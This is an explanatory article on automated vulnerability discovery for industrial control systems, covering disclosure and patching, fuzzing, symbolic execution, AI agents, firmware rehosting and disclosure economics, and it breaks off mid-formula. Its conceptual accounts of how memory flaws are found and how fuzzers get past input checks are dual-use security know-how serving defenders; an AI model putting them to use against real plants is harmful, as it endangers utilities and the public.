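# Automated vulnerability discovery and the security of connected industrial systems

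## Industrial control systems and how software flaws are found, fixed and exploited

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of software to search other software for security flaws. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software that someone can use to make a system do what it should not. Programmers have had tools for this for decades. Since 2025 the most capable have been AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a terminal or a code analyser over many steps. Much of the software they can search runs power grids, waterworks and factories. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from the information technology (IT) of offices. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT broadly in its 2023 guide to OT security, including the heating controls and door locks of a large building as well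 as the systems that run refineries and railways.

### A pumping station

A town might use a small pumping station to lift water into a tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the water level. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer in a cabinet beside the pumps, reads the sensor, compares the level with a target the operators have chosen, and switches the pumps on or off. The pumps change the level, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is called a control loop, and it runs without anyone on site.

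Operators use a screen on the network to watch the level and the alarms and to change the target. An engineer writes the PLC's program on an engineering workstation, typically an ordinary PC with the vendor's programming software, and loads it into the controller. A remote-access link lets staff diagnose a fault without driving out to the hill, and NIST notes that field sites often have one. The utility might also clamp a vibration sensor to each pump to send readings to the pump's manufacturer over the mobile network. That sensor would be part of the Internet of Things (IoT), the physical devices that have embedded software and a network connection. Vendors usually ship the software built into the sensor and the PLC, called firmware, without its source code, the readable text that programmers write, so the utility can't easily check what is inside.

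Stations like this were once isolated and used specialised hardware and message formats that few outsiders knew. Cheap standard networking, ordinary operating systems and remote access have since replaced much of that. The town can now run its station from an office, but the station also has the flaws of ordinary software.

### From discovery to repair

Suppose the PLC's firmware has a flaw in the code that handles incoming messages, and a certain kind of malformed message lets the sender replace the controller's program. The flaw has been there since the controller was installed, but it does no harm until somebody finds it.

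CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out six phases for handling a flaw: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. A researcher searches a device's firmware, by hand or with automated tools, and finds a flaw. She reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if she needs help. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against other reports, and writes and tests a fix. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner bodies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan recommend that the vendor answer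 the researcher within a stated time, let her check the fix, and look for other flaws of the same class in its products.

Researchers and vendors long disagreed about when to tell the public about a flaw. Some handled flaws privately, while some researchers published immediately, without telling the vendor. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes the compromise that has become normal practice, in which the vendor gets a fixed period to release a patch before the details are published. CISA and its partners point out that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because an attacker may independently find the same flaw during it.

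A published flaw usually gets an entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) says that a complete record gives the affected products and versions, the type of flaw, its root cause and impact, and whether a fix is available. A flaw is called a zero-day while the vendor has no fix, usually because the vendor does not know of it. Once it is published, it is called a known flaw, whether or not a given device has the patch. These labels fit poorly when the flaw is in an old controller that its maker no longer supports, because the flaw is public but will never be fixed.

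In CERT/CC's table of roles, finders, vendors and coordinators share the early phases, but only the deployer is responsible for deployment. For the pumping station, the deployer is the town's water utility. Somebody there has to notice the advisory, know that the station has the affected model and firmware version, get the patch, test it, find a time to install it and make sure that the pumps still run afterwards. Knowing whether the station is affected can be difficult. NIST's list of common OT weaknesses includes organisations not knowing which makes, models and versions they own.

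### From discovery to attack

An attacker starts from the same mistake in the same firmware. They may find it on their own, while it is a zero-day, or wait for the CVE record, which lists the product, the versions and the type of flaw. CISA and its partners advise vendors against silent fixes, which keep this information from attackers by not mentioning the flaw. Customers are much less likely to install an update if they do not know that it closes a security hole.

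To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Many flaws allow less than they first appear to. For example, a flaw may only let the attacker crash a device. Even an exploit that runs the attacker's own code on a controller does not always give full control of it. *OT:ICEFALL*, a 2022 investigation of industrial products by the security company Forescout, explains that the code may run on only one of several specialised processors in the device.

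The exploit also has to reach the PLC. In a well-run utility, the PLC is not connected directly to the internet, so an attacker has to get in another way. One route is the remote-access link, which CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) calls a major weakness. Another is the office network, if staff use the same accounts there and in the plant. The standard defence is segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in in one part does not reach the controllers in another.

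Finally, the attacker has to know what to do with the pumps. Switching them off is crude, and the town would notice when the tank ran low. Causing lasting damage requires some understanding of the physical process and its safeguards. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites often have a separate safety system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Traditionally, this system is not connected to the control network, though NIST describes newer designs that link the two.

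Publishing a software flaw and its patch helps an attacker the same day, but it helps the town only once the patch is running on the utility's control equipment.

### Why plants patch slowly

In an office, the IT department can install a patch overnight, soon after its release, and anyone whose computer fails to restart can borrow a spare. Office security programmes generally put the confidentiality of data first, then its integrity, then availability. For industrial plants, NIST puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. Restarting a controller may interrupt a process that cannot simply stop, so engineers have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Patching can also go wrong, and people depend on the machine being patched. An operator may well be right to delay a patch until the next planned shutdown.

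The patch may also arrive late. Control software is so closely tied to the equipment it runs that each change needs long and expensive testing to make sure it hasn't broken anything. The vendor tests the patch, the plant tests it again, and some systems must also be formally revalidated. CISA and its partners would like plants to try patches on equipment that is not in service, but they concede that this is not always feasible and can cost too much. They suggest that plants that can't do this ask the vendor how it tested the patch. A station with two controllers can update one while the other runs, but a station with only one has to stop or have someone on site work the pumps by hand.

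The age of OT equipment also makes it harder to secure. NIST estimates that office computers last three to five years and OT components ten to fifteen. Whole systems can last more than twenty. Over that time a vendor may drop support for a product or decline to write a patch for it, and old controllers often lack the memory and processing power for added security functions. If the owner installs another company's security software without the vendor's approval, the vendor may withdraw its support, and there may be no other company that can service the machine. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) adds that owners of certified equipment may run it only with a defined set of software. Lee works for Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco.

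CISA and its partners want devices such as the remote-access gateway patched on a faster schedule than the controllers behind them, because the gateway is closer to an office computer and also keeps intruders out. The PLC can wait for its patch if the utility protects it in the meantime. The utility can cut the list of machines allowed to communicate with the controller, monitor the traffic, and place a firewall in front that recognises and drops messages that try to use the flaw. Lee argues that this kind of protection suits OT rather well, because a controller exchanges messages with a handful of known machines and any other traffic is easy to spot. He is sceptical of the older idea that a plant can simply stay disconnected, because staff and contractors put in temporary links to get a job done and often leave them in place.

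The maker of the PLC did not write all of the PLC's firmware. It may have bought the runtime, the part that executes the control program, from a specialist. According to Forescout, one such runtime, CODESYS, is in devices from hundreds of manufacturers. When a shared component has a flaw, the component's maker has to fix the code, and then each device maker has to adopt the fix, test it and release new firmware before plants can begin installing it. Forescout also found that device makers often do not report such flaws in their own products, in which case the utility cannot tell from the PLC vendor's advisories that its controller is affected. The additional work for device makers does not delay attackers, and what attackers learn about the component in one brand of controller may apply to another, though they will probably have to adapt the exploit.

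### Controllers that accept any command

Attackers often don't need a software flaw. Machines in a plant communicate using protocols, which are agreed formats for messages, and engineers designed many of these when only trusted equipment was on the network. When the workstation tells the PLC to stop pump two, nothing in the message proves who sent it. An intruder's laptop on the same network can send the same message, and the PLC will stop the pump, as it was designed to do.

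CISA and its partners write that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. Security researchers call equipment that lacks these protections "insecure by design". Forescout notes that such weaknesses have not always received CVE entries, because they are not mistakes in the usual sense. A utility could therefore install every available patch and still have a controller that accepts commands from anyone who can reach it.

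Secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few operators use them. CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water, to find out why, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports their answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Some protective messages in electrical systems must arrive within three milliseconds, and operators fear that a slow device will miss the limit if it has to check a signature first. They also worry that a digital certificate will expire unnoticed and that the controller will then discard a safety message. The resistance is partly due to many operators mistakenly thinking that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. A signature alone is enough to show who sent a command and that nobody has altered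 it. A utility can also keep its existing PLC and put a gateway in front of it to check signatures, although the connection between the gateway and the PLC remains unprotected.

If a controller accepts any command, another flaw in its firmware adds little to what an intruder on its network can already do. Automated flaw-finding is therefore likely to matter more for the machines between an intruder and the controller: the remote-access gateway, the firewall between office and plant, and the engineering workstation. These mostly run ordinary software, the kind on which people first build and test search tools. The usual way to protect a controller that nobody can patch is to segment the network, but segmentation also depends on software with flaws.

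### When the finding is automated

Finding a flaw, writing an exploit, checking a report and drafting a fix are all work on software, so a machine that is good at one may be good at the others, and both attackers and defenders can use it. Discussing the newest AI models, Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* argues that anything that allows people to search for flaws on an industrial scale benefits both sides. The company sells security products for industrial networks and so benefits from alarm about these models, but this claim is hard to dispute. It also expects such tools to have more difficulty with industrial equipment, because the search often requires the physical device and knowledge of what the device controls, which would slow attackers and defenders alike.

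To finish the repair, somebody has to agree to the outage, drive up the hill to the pump room, install the firmware and watch the tank fill. Finding flaws faster doesn't shorten any of these steps. It doesn't have to mean more outages either, since one firmware release can fix fifty flaws and takes one shutdown to install. Flaws that the vendor's own tools catch before the product ships never need a patch in the field. Lee sees software slowly improving as AI tools work through decades of old mistakes, but thinks organisations may not be able to keep up with the pace of patching.

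The fix-deployment rate is the share of flaws known to defenders whose fix is running on the affected devices before an attacker can use the flaw. Automated tools might find ten times as many flaws in the station's equipment while the utility patches exactly as it does now. If attackers still took as long to turn a published flaw into an exploit, the rate would not change, but ten times as many known flaws would be unpatched at any moment, and an attacker may need only one. If the tools also wrote exploits faster, the rate would fall. However, attackers could have found some of those flaws anyway, and without the tools the town would never have heard of them. Whether automating the finding but not the fixing makes the town safer or less safe depends on which of these effects is larger.

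## How automated tools search software and firmware for flaws

Suppose the flaw in the pumping station's controller works as follows. The controller reads the first four bytes of each message (a byte is a number from 0 to 255) and compares them with a fixed value that marks maintenance messages. If they do not match, it ignores the message. If they match, it copies the rest of the message into a 64-byte space in memory without first checking the length. Anything beyond 64 bytes overwrites the neighbouring memory. This is a memory error, which attackers can sometimes use to take over a program.

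Five kinds of tools could find this flaw: static analysis, fuzzing, symbolic execution, trained classifiers and AI agents. Some work from the code alone, and others need a copy of the program they can run.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code for flaws without running it. The tool takes in the source code, or an approximation of it recovered from the compiled program, and builds a map of which instructions can follow which and where each value comes from, which it then searches. Some tools look for known dangerous patterns, such as a copy with no length limit. Others use taint analysis, which marks all data from outside the program as tainted and traces where it goes. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, also describe tools that store the code as a database so that analysts can query it.

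In the controller, a taint analysis would mark the incoming message, follow it past the comparison to the copy, and report that outside data reaches a fixed-size buffer without a length check. The tool doesn't need to work out the four bytes, because it follows both sides of every branch.

Static analysis can raise false alarms because its map includes routes that the program can never take, which is why Bajaj and colleagues call it an over-approximation. If an earlier function already rejects long messages but the tool fails to connect that check to the copy, it reports a harmless copy as a flaw. Static analysis also misses flaws that nobody has written a rule for. If a controller accepts a new program without asking for a password, the tool has no dangerous instruction to match. The flaw is a missing password check, which only someone who knows what the device should do can recognize.

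### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of generated inputs and watching for failures. *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash* (Muench, Stijohann and colleagues, 2018) traces the term to 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed programs random data. A finding is an input that makes the program crash or hang, so anyone can check it by running the input again.

Random data works poorly on the controller because only one of the 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possible four-byte values triggers the branch. At a thousand messages a second, a fuzzer would need about fifty days on average to find that value, and until then it would test only the code that ignores messages.

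Coverage-guided fuzzing uses feedback from each run to choose later inputs. Its best-known early example is AFL, an open-source fuzzer from 2014. The tester inserts small markers throughout the program to record which parts of the code each run reaches. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) describes a loop in which the fuzzer picks an input from a queue, makes copies with random changes, and runs the program on each copy. The queue starts with a few ordinary inputs, and any copy that takes a new route through the code joins it for use in later rounds. The changes are crude. *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (2025) lists more than thirty, including adding a small number to a byte and overwriting a whole block with a single value. Researchers call this greybox fuzzing because the fuzzer uses a little information about the program's structure. Whitebox fuzzers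 analyse the program more closely, but *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) notes that this takes more time.

If the controller compares the four bytes one at a time and stops at the first mismatch, each correct byte takes the program one step further, and the step shows up in the coverage record. The fuzzer needs at most 256 tries to find the first byte, which it keeps, and at most 256 more for each byte after that. Finding all four takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or about a second. For a value of *n* bytes, guessing everything at once takes up to 256ⁿ tries, while guessing byte by byte takes at most 256 × *n*. At the same speed, an eight-byte value would take nearly 600 million years to find the first way and about two seconds the second way. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) gives a more general version of this comparison, for pieces of any size.

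The limit of 1,024 assumes a fuzzer that always changes the right byte and tries its values in order. An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer picks both the byte and the value at random. Each try then has a 1 in 1,024 chance (4 bytes × 256 values) of being the next correct step, so the four steps take 4,096 tries on average, even if the fuzzer always builds on its best input so far. That is four times the limit, but about a million times fewer tries than blind guessing needs. Bohme's *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* gives the same figure of 4,096 for a toy program that crashes on one four-letter word.

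However, processors usually compare all four bytes in one instruction, so three correct bytes produce exactly the same coverage as none, and the fuzzer again has one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing the value. A 2016 mailing-list post, *Make AFL-fuzzing wide constants more viable with another llvm pass*, proposed rewriting the program before testing so that each wide comparison becomes a series of one-byte comparisons. *ROSA* (2025) treats the problem as largely historical. Newer fuzzers either split comparisons in this way or observe the comparison as it happens and copy the expected value into the right place in the input.

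Checksums are a related obstacle. A checksum is a number computed from the rest of a message so that the receiver can detect damage, and almost any random change to the message makes the checksum wrong. *WEIZZ* (2019) describes both checksums and fixed values as roadblocks that random changes rarely get past, although some fuzzers can recognise a likely checksum test.

A fuzzer finds only flaws that make the program fail visibly, so it misses a missing password check. It also tests only the parts of a program that it can send inputs to. Somebody has to write a harness, a small piece of code that passes the generated inputs to the right function, and Bajaj and colleagues note that many projects have too few of them. Fuzzers also struggle with timing flaws, such as errors that occur only when two parts of a program run within a very short time of each other. Until that happens, no new code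 runs, so the coverage record doesn't show that the fuzzer is getting closer. Bajaj and colleagues found one such flaw that had survived four years of continuous fuzzing and several rounds of human review.

### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for values that make the program reach a given point. For the controller, the tool labels the four bytes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and steps through the code, recording a condition at every branch. At the comparison, execution splits into two paths, one where the bytes equal the fixed value and one where they do not. The tool passes the first path's conditions to a constraint solver, which finds four bytes that satisfy them. One query replaces up to 1,024 runs and works whether the controller compares the bytes together or one at a time. The tool then continues to the copy, adds the condition that the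 message has more than 64 bytes left, and solves again to produce a complete message that triggers the memory error.

This works well on a program with one branch. Each further branch that depends on the input can double the number of paths. Ten independent yes-or-no checks give 1,024 paths, and thirty-two give 4.3 billion, the same as the number of possible values for the four bytes. A loop that runs once for every byte of the message adds a path for each possible message length. Researchers call this path explosion. The tool can skip paths or stop at a certain depth, but it may then miss the flaw. It also fails when the solver can't solve a condition, such as one that involves encryption.

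One compromise, which Bajaj and colleagues call dynamic symbolic execution, is to follow a single real input through the program and then solve for a variation that takes the other path at one branch. In 2016, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest for fully automatic systems, teams were already combining a solver with a fuzzer. The fuzzer covers most of the program quickly, and the solver helps when the fuzzer gets stuck at a check like the four-byte one.

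### Trained classifiers

Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise vulnerable code from examples. They start with pieces of code labelled vulnerable or safe and convert each into a form the network can process, such as a sequence of symbols or a graph of how values move. Training adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match the labels. Given new code, the network returns a score for each function or line, or a predicted type of flaw. A high score counts as a find. The network might well flag the controller's message handler because it resembles other functions with unchecked copies, but it would not supply a message that triggers the error.

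Many of the functions that a classifier scores highly are false alarms, because most code is sound. In a hypothetical program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a classifier might flag nine in ten of the flawed functions and one in twenty of the others. It would then flag nine flawed functions and about 500 sound ones, so a reviewer would find one real flaw for every 57 functions checked. The list is still a better place to start than the whole program. Classifiers are likely to miss flaws that look unlike their training examples, and a model that analyzes one function at a time cannot account for a length check in another.

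Researchers first gave large language models much the same job. They also used the models to help the older tools by filtering out static analysers' false alarms or writing starting inputs for fuzzers.

### AI agents

An AI agent can run any of the tools above, read the result and decide what to try next. Bajaj and colleagues, who have used agents on operating systems, drivers, firmware and web applications, divide the work into five phases.

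The agent begins by surveying the target to learn where data comes in, how the parts fit together and which open-source libraries the makers used. It then narrows the search to certain parts and types of flaw. For the controller, that would probably mean memory errors in the code that reads messages. Next it forms a hypothesis, for example that a long maintenance message overruns the memory set aside for it. To test this, the agent reads the fixed four-byte value in the code, puts it at the front of a test message and sends the message to a copy of the software. If nothing happens, it revises the hypothesis or drops it. The last phase depends on what people want done with a confirmed flaw, such as reporting or patching it.

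Agents can look for flaws that no general rule describes. They can work out from the code what a program is for and write a check specific to that program. This makes them better suited than the older tools to cases like the missing password. They can also write the harnesses that fuzzers lack. For the timing flaw, an agent identified the related functions and directed a fuzzer to spend more time on them.

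The order of work seems to matter. When Bajaj and colleagues gave agents the recovered code of a driver straight away, the agents fixed on patterns common in such code and sometimes ignored what the driver did. The agents formed better hypotheses when they had to list what might be wrong with a driver of that kind before reading its code.

It is hard to know what an agent has missed. The agent may form ten hypotheses and drop some without testing them, perhaps because of an outdated document or a note from an earlier session, and the user may never find out. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job it loses track of earlier findings. The largest models are also expensive to run for long periods.

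### False alarms and confirmation

Most of these methods produce a claim about the code, and a vendor that receives one has to spend an engineer's time checking whether it is true. Bajaj and colleagues report that most of the hypotheses agents formed about drivers were false, and that a person still had to sort through those left after automatic checks.

The usual way to check a suspected flaw is to run the program on an input that should trigger it. Since a memory error doesn't always stop a program, testers often build a version with sanitizers, added checks that halt the program as soon as it misuses memory. Where running the software was too difficult, Bajaj and colleagues used symbolic execution instead. An agent wrote a script for the suspect code, at most three layers of function calls deep, and a solver determined whether any input could reach that code and cause the error. This ruled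 out many suspected flaws that a length check in another function already prevented. The agents also tried to write a complete triggering input for the solver to check. This rarely worked, but when it did, the flaw was very likely real.

A report of a flaw can be wrong even when it comes with a working demonstration. On about 25 web applications, agents produced more than 200 reports, each with a demonstration that they had run themselves. A second round of agents cut the list in half, but many of the remaining reports were still wrong. Some of the demonstrations worked only in a test environment that lacked conditions present in the real system. In another case, an agent reported that one user could get at another's data, but the application was designed to give both users access to it. For some reports, the researchers patched the suspect code and ran the demonstration again to see whether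 it failed. This test gives good evidence about the cause, but it would not have shown that the report about the two users was wrong, because the behaviour was real and intended.

A single fault can also cause thousands of failures during fuzzing. In the survey paper *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Li, Wang and Zhou (2026) ran several fuzzers on firmware. One reported 27,987 hangs in 1,065 firmware files, and another reported 2,987 hangs in 1,301 files, mainly because the first does not merge duplicates. The number of crashes or hangs is therefore a poor measure of the number of flaws.

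### What makes firmware harder

All five methods require a copy of the program that the tester can read or run. Firmware can be hard to obtain because vendors may encrypt it or lock it inside the chip. Fasano, Ballo and colleagues note in *SoK*, a 2021 survey, that extracting it sometimes takes specialised laboratory equipment.

Testers get machine code, usually without the names and data descriptions that programmers rely on. A decompiler turns machine code back into something like source code, but its reconstruction of much of what the vendor removed is guesswork. Bajaj and colleagues found agents ineffective on raw machine code. When the agents used a decompiler, they raised fewer false alarms if it had recovered the data types correctly, and did better still if another model had given the functions sensible names. For the simplest devices, the file may not show where in memory the code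 belongs, and without that address the references inside the program point to the wrong places. Li and colleagues tried three tools for finding the address, and the best gave a plausible one for 2,468 of 4,571 files.

The firmware of a larger device, such as a router or gateway, may contain hundreds or thousands of files that depend on one another in undocumented ways. Following one piece of outside data can lead through a script, a settings file and several programs. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a single agent lost track of the data's origin before it finished tracing the path. They let each agent delegate part of its task to a new agent, which examined a single directory, file or function and reported back. About 71% of the flaws their system reported were real.

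Agents can partly make up for the missing source code, because much firmware contains old copies of open-source software. Bajaj and colleagues had an agent identify the open-source projects in a device, check whether known flaws in them were still present, and look for new flaws in the public code. It then had to show that the same code was in the device and that outside data could reach it. The agent reported that the device used blank encryption keys for Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. When the researchers insisted on a test, it asked them to buy a Bluetooth traffic recorder and recommended brands and models. The agent withdrew the finding after the recordings showed that the traffic was not encrypted at all and that the code with the blank keys never ran.

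Running firmware is harder than reading it because firmware is written for one chip and a fixed set of attached parts, such as sensors, radios and motor drives. By contrast, a desktop program relies on its operating system for whatever it needs, and nearly all desktop computers use the same family of processors. If the pumping station's firmware starts up on an ordinary computer, it gets no reading from the level sensor and may wait for one indefinitely. To measure how varied the hardware is, Fasano and colleagues counted the different built-in or attached components in descriptions of 2,574 chips and found 14,715. They then simulated an engineer who writes a software imitation of every component in one chip, moves on to another chosen at random, and reuses earlier work where possible. After 194 chips that run Linux, the engineer still had to imitate about eleven new components, on average,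 for the next one.

Testing on the device itself avoids this, but it is slow. A restart can take minutes, and buying a thousand controllers is harder than starting a thousand copies of a program. Muench and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which fuzzing left a PLC unresponsive until somebody switched the power off and on.

Muench and colleagues planted five kinds of memory error in each of two widely used software libraries and triggered them on four systems, for ten tests per system.

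| System | Crash or reboot at once | Later crash, or hang | Wrong output or no visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop version of Linux | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Router with a reduced Linux | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Network camera with a small embedded operating system | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Development board with no operating system | 0 | 3 | 7 |

A fuzzer that watches for crashes would have caught everything on the desktop system but nothing immediately on the board. The comparison covers only one device of each kind, but the explanation is general. Desktop processors have a memory management unit, which stops a program when it tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use, and desktop software adds its own checks. Small devices often have neither, so the program keeps running with damaged data. This can also happen on PLCs. Muench and colleagues put the PLCs from the 2013 experiment in the same class as the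 camera. An attacker who knows about a flaw on such a device can exploit it without causing a crash.

### Rehosting

Rehosting means running a device's firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the device. Fasano and colleagues distinguish it from full emulation, which aims to reproduce a piece of hardware completely. A rehosted system reproduces only what a particular firmware needs for a particular kind of test. Testers can inspect any part of memory, start many copies at once and reset them quickly. Rehosting can also reveal silent memory errors, because the computer imitating the device can run checks that the real chip does not. In Muench and colleagues' experiments, six such checks caught every memory error the fuzzer triggered, and fuzzing was faster than on the physical device when they could imitate the whole device.

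The difficulty is deciding what responses to supply in place of the missing hardware. Some systems forward each request to a real device. The responses are then correct, but each running copy needs its own device, and the communication slows testing. Others treat every response as an unknown and use symbolic execution. Fasano and colleagues point out that this includes responses the real hardware would never give, which causes false alarms, and that the paths multiply even in small programs. Many recent tools have the fuzzer generate plausible responses, which keeps the program running, but these may be just as unrealistic. Testers can also build an accurate model from the chip's manual or its drivers' source code, and language models can now do some of this work, but an outside tester with only a firmware file often has neither the manual nor the code.

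Li and colleagues tested general-purpose fuzzers on 4,571 firmware files for small devices with one common type of processor. About a third of the files (1,580) ran well enough for at least one fuzzer to work on them. In one-hour runs, the fuzzers reached about 10% of the code on average and reported crashes in more than a third of the files they could run. The researchers randomly picked 100 crashes from runs that had reached at least 10% of the code and gave them to an automatic diagnosis tool, which produced an answer for 98. When the researchers traced those 98 by hand, they found that faults in the emulation had caused all of them and that the tool had not identified the true cause of any.

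Some of the false crashes occurred because the fuzzers used a standard memory layout, while each device arranges its memory differently. When firmware used a valid address outside the standard layout, the fuzzers recorded a crash. This accounted for about 70% of the false crashes from one fuzzer. Others occurred because the fuzzers sent interrupts, the signals that hardware uses to get the processor's attention, before the firmware had set up the relevant part. Real hardware would not do this. Firmware also often waits for hardware by counting. One program took more than three million steps to wait a second and a half, so two of the fuzzers classified it as hung.

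Runs longer than an hour would probably reach more of the code. The tools also had to work without any documents, whereas a manufacturer with the source code and the chip manuals could do much better. A sample of 98 doesn't show that none of the crashes were real. One fuzzer alone reported more than 200,000, and if one in a hundred of those were real, there would be more than 2,000 real crashes, though they would be hard to find among the rest. Researchers have known about most of these obstacles for some time. Wright, Moeglein and colleagues (2020) listed 28 common challenges in *Challenges in Firmware Re-Hosting, Emulation, and Analysis*, and when Li and colleagues reviewed the problems named in earlier surveys, they found none fully solved.

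Devices that run Linux are easier to imitate in software, because the operating system stands between most programs and the hardware. Testers can replace its core, the kernel, with a standard one and keep the rest. Still, *FirmAE* (2020) reported that a leading tool of the time could run only 183 of 1,124 router and camera firmware files. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes failures at every stage of startup. The imitation may use the wrong processor model, or links between files may be broken. A startup script may wait for hardware settings that do not exist, or a service may repeatedly check for a file that another part of the device would normally create. Older tools apply a fixed list of repairs and stop at any failure not on it.

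In 2026 several groups gave this repair work to AI agents. The agent reads the error messages, makes a change and restarts the firmware, repeating this until the device's network services respond. Shen, Zhang and Xu (2026) used this approach in *FirmPilot* to get web services running in about half of 10,033 firmware files, twice the share that an older tool managed. They limit what the agents may change and require evidence for each change, because an agent free to invent missing settings could produce a copy that responds but matches no device in use. A crash in a repaired copy may also come from the repair, so someone still has to try the same input on the real device.

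## Theory: who gains when finding flaws becomes cheaper

People argued about whether looking for flaws is worthwhile long before AI agents could do it. Some stated their arguments mathematically, so anyone familiar with a pumping station can check which of their assumptions fail there.

### Rescorla's doubt

The usual reason for searching is that attackers can't use a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, checked this against records of flaws published between 1997 and 2002. He imagines a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor publishes the flaw and the fix together, and attackers go after everyone who has not installed the fix. If she keeps quiet, there is some chance *r* that an attacker finds the flaw too. The attacker then uses it in secret until somebody notices, and it becomes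 public anyway. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

*r* × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks.

With *r* = 0.1, secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as public ones before reporting was worthwhile. Rescorla thought they usually do less, because few attackers know about a flaw until it is published, when all of them can read about it.

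Rescorla estimated *r* from the rate at which people found flaws. If searching uses up the supply of flaws, people should find fewer as a program ages. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no significant decline. When he grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, he found a clear decline only for those from 1999. Pooling all 1,391 usable records exaggerates the decline, because the study covered too few years for many old flaws to turn up. Even so, the pooled data gave a half-life of about 2.5 years at best, and he could not rule out that searching had no effect on the supply.

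The case for reporting flaws is weaker for industrial equipment in one way. The harm from public attacks depends on how long devices stay unpatched, and a controller that nobody can patch stays exposed until the owner replaces it. Rescorla names slow patching as a main reason published flaws do so much damage, and says faster patching would strengthen the case for disclosure. But a utility that reads an advisory can block the dangerous messages at a firewall without installing anything, and Rescorla's calculation leaves out this benefit.

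His conclusion is also narrower than his title, covering only the routine publication of new examples of familiar kinds of flaw. He says research into automatic discovery may well be worthwhile. His records come from a time when people searched for flaws mostly by hand. The inequality still holds, but *r* may be very different now.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

In 2017 two groups tried to measure rediscovery directly. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated that others rediscover about 6% of flaws within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, replied with a larger set of records and at first reported 15% to 20%. Soon after publication, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. The revised paper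 gives an overall rate of 12.7%, still above the 1% to 9% of earlier studies. The rate ranges from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original flaw's disclosure.

At RAND's 6% rediscovery rate, secret attacks would have to do almost 16 times as much damage as public ones to justify reporting. At 12.7%, they would have to do about seven times as much. But a controller may stay in use for fifteen years, whereas a browser version lasts weeks. If 6% of the remaining flaws were rediscovered each year, an attacker or somebody else would find about 60% of them over the controller's life, and reporting would be justified even if secret attacks did somewhat less damage than public ones. This estimate assumes a constant rate and uses figures from popular software that many people search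 for flaws. The yearly rate could be far lower for a little-known controller.

AI agents probably raise *r*, because many people now search with the same few models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI tools could find real flaws that other AI tools had already found, when given the source files that contained them. The tools found most of the flaws, though never all in one run. Scanning four times instead of once turned up about 12 to 20 more flaws per model. Dividing the runs among different models turned up still more, because the models miss only some of the same flaws.

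They do overlap, however. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave eight agents the same set of flawed code changes to review. The best four each found about three-quarters of the flaws. If three such agents made mistakes independently, together they would miss only one flaw in 64 (0.25³). The top three combined missed about one in ten, and adding the other five hardly helped. All eight missed the same 23 flaws. Both experiments used source code, so the overlap may be smaller for firmware, where the result depends more on the searcher's tools for recovering the code.

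A high *r* helps defenders who can patch, because each flaw in an attacker's secret stock becomes useless once a defender also finds and fixes it. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an earlier simulation by Houghton, Greene and Ellis in which, for this reason, better search tools were worth much more to defenders than to attackers. Skilled attackers already found flaws without tools, while tools let many more defenders search. Attackers have since started using the tools too.

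### More effort on both sides

The offence-defence balance describes how much attackers gain from their effort compared with defenders. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this balance can change as both sides search harder for flaws, even if their efforts stay equal.

Suppose a system has *N* flaws, and each side puts in enough effort to find *e* of them. Each of the attackers' finds escapes the defenders with probability (*N* − *e*)/*N*, so the attackers end up with

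*e* × (*N* − *e*)/*N*

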